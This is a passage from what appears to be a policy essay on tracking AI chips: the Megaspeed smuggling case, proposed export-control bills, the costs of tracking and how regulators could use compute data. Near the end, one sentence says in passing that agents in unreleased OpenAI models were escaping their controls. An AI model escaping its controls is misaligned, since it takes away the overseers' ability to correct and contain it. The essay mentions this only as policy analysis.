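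The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses three men of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and others, including customers with ties to the Chinese military. One of the men is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so no court has tested the allegations. Viviani (2026) reports in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that the servers were worth $2.5 billion. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 67,000 chips, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

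Other estimates are much higher and less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays a claim by The Information, a technology news site, that a network around Megaspeed's former chief executive moved 240,000 banned chips to China. If the claim is right, those chips could support seven such runs at once.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement that it still stands by, it said that the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026)). The strength of this defence depends on how reliable inspections are. Prosecutors allege that smugglers passed American inspections by using "dummy" servers, replicas that stood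 in for the real ones after those had gone to China (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). An inspector can't detect such replicas by counting boxes, but could probably do so by making each chip answer a coded message.

Nvidia had also dismissed the accusations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips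 Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

Much of the publicity concerned Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Warren telling the hearing that this was not the main question and that she wanted to know why the government had let the sales happen. Much of the information came from Nvidia, which is a problem for compute tracking because Nvidia earned more by selling more. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts Nvidia's contracts with Megaspeed at $13.3 billion and reports that Nvidia will now require tracking for some foreign customers.

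### Chips in the defence bill

Congress may soon require some chip tracking. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, contains three bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The text went to the House Rules Committee the next day, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so these three bills have a much better chance of becoming law than any of the frontier model bills.

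The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Match Act covers chipmaking machines, and the package of bills would press allied countries to stop servicing those machines in Chinese factories. Beijing has denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

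The Chip Security Act is the most important measure for tracking chips. As introduced in 2025, it would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, and sellers to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that chips had been diverted. A location check would have been useful in the Megaspeed case, because a server in China could not have responded quickly enough to appear to be in Malaysia, and a dummy server could not have responded at all.

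These bills would be of little use to a US licensing office. They would track chips that leave the country, but most of the developers that a licence would cover train their models in the United States, and the bills would not require anyone to report those training runs to the regulator.

### What tracking costs

A duty to report training runs affects a handful of companies and reveals almost nothing about ordinary people. Customer checks collect more information, because a cloud company would have to keep identity records for many businesses that never train a frontier model. A high spending threshold would exempt most of these businesses. Monitoring what people ask a finished model would be far more intrusive, as Ansari notes.

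Some methods reveal very little. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would tell the auditor nothing about the calculations they run. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, but it could also be busy for innocent reasons, so officials would need a way to follow up without halting a company's work over a false alarm.

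Foreign buyers may object even to a crude location check. A government that watched Washington cut off Fable in June will wonder whether a chip that reports its position could also be switched off. Congress could reduce that fear by forbidding remote shutdown, though a later Congress could repeal the ban. If buyers turned to Chinese chips instead, American officials would be unable to track those chips. Huang similarly argues for selling older chips to China because it keeps the country dependent on American technology, though he has an obvious interest in the sales.

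Reports and a registry would cost little compared with the chips. Checking them would cost more, because somebody has to visit warehouses abroad and pursue shell companies. The records can also be wrong for years before anyone acts. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes institutions that bought chips while on an official American blacklist.

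Evasion will probably get easier. A registry that starts in 2027 would miss the chips people already own unless owners had to register them. China makes its own AI chips, which an American registry would not list. If developers learn to spread one training run over many distant sites, officials could no longer find it by looking for a single huge cluster. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if distributed training advanced, or if more compute stopped producing better models.

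### What a licensing office could do with the data

Tracking would be most useful if a strong licence were required before training or internal deployment. Suppose the company trained Heron for 90 days, using 10²⁶ FLOP, and finished on 1 March 2027. A training-run report would have reached the regulator around 1 December 2026, four months before the planned launch. In that time, evaluators could have inspected the company's security and prepared a test on a simulated power station. Without a report, they might not have heard of Heron until the company applied to release it, and might never have heard of it if the company kept it for its own staff.

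Officials could also check a developer's declared compute against the chips it had available. If a company declared a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, but had 50,000 chips available for 90 days, those chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁶. The discrepancy would give an auditor a reason to ask for the usage logs, but it would not prove the company had lied, because it might have used half the chips to serve customers. Officials could find unreleased models this way, such as the ones OpenAI had in the summer, though the logs would not have shown that the agents were escaping their controls.

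Belfield would go further and make access to advanced chips conditional on obeying the rules. This could deter a rich developer more than a fine would, because a company that can't get chips can't train its next model. It would also give officials another way to punish a company they disliked, so it would need the same published standard and quick appeal as the licence.

None of these measures can bring back published weights. Training Heron would take about 32,000 chips, but a model as large as Kimi K3 can run on about 35, which a small company could rent for a month for around $50,000. To find every group of 35 chips, officials would have to monitor a large share of the world's universities and technology firms, and they could not tell from a chip's location which model it was running. A copy of the weights that nobody is using needs no chips and can be stored on a drive.
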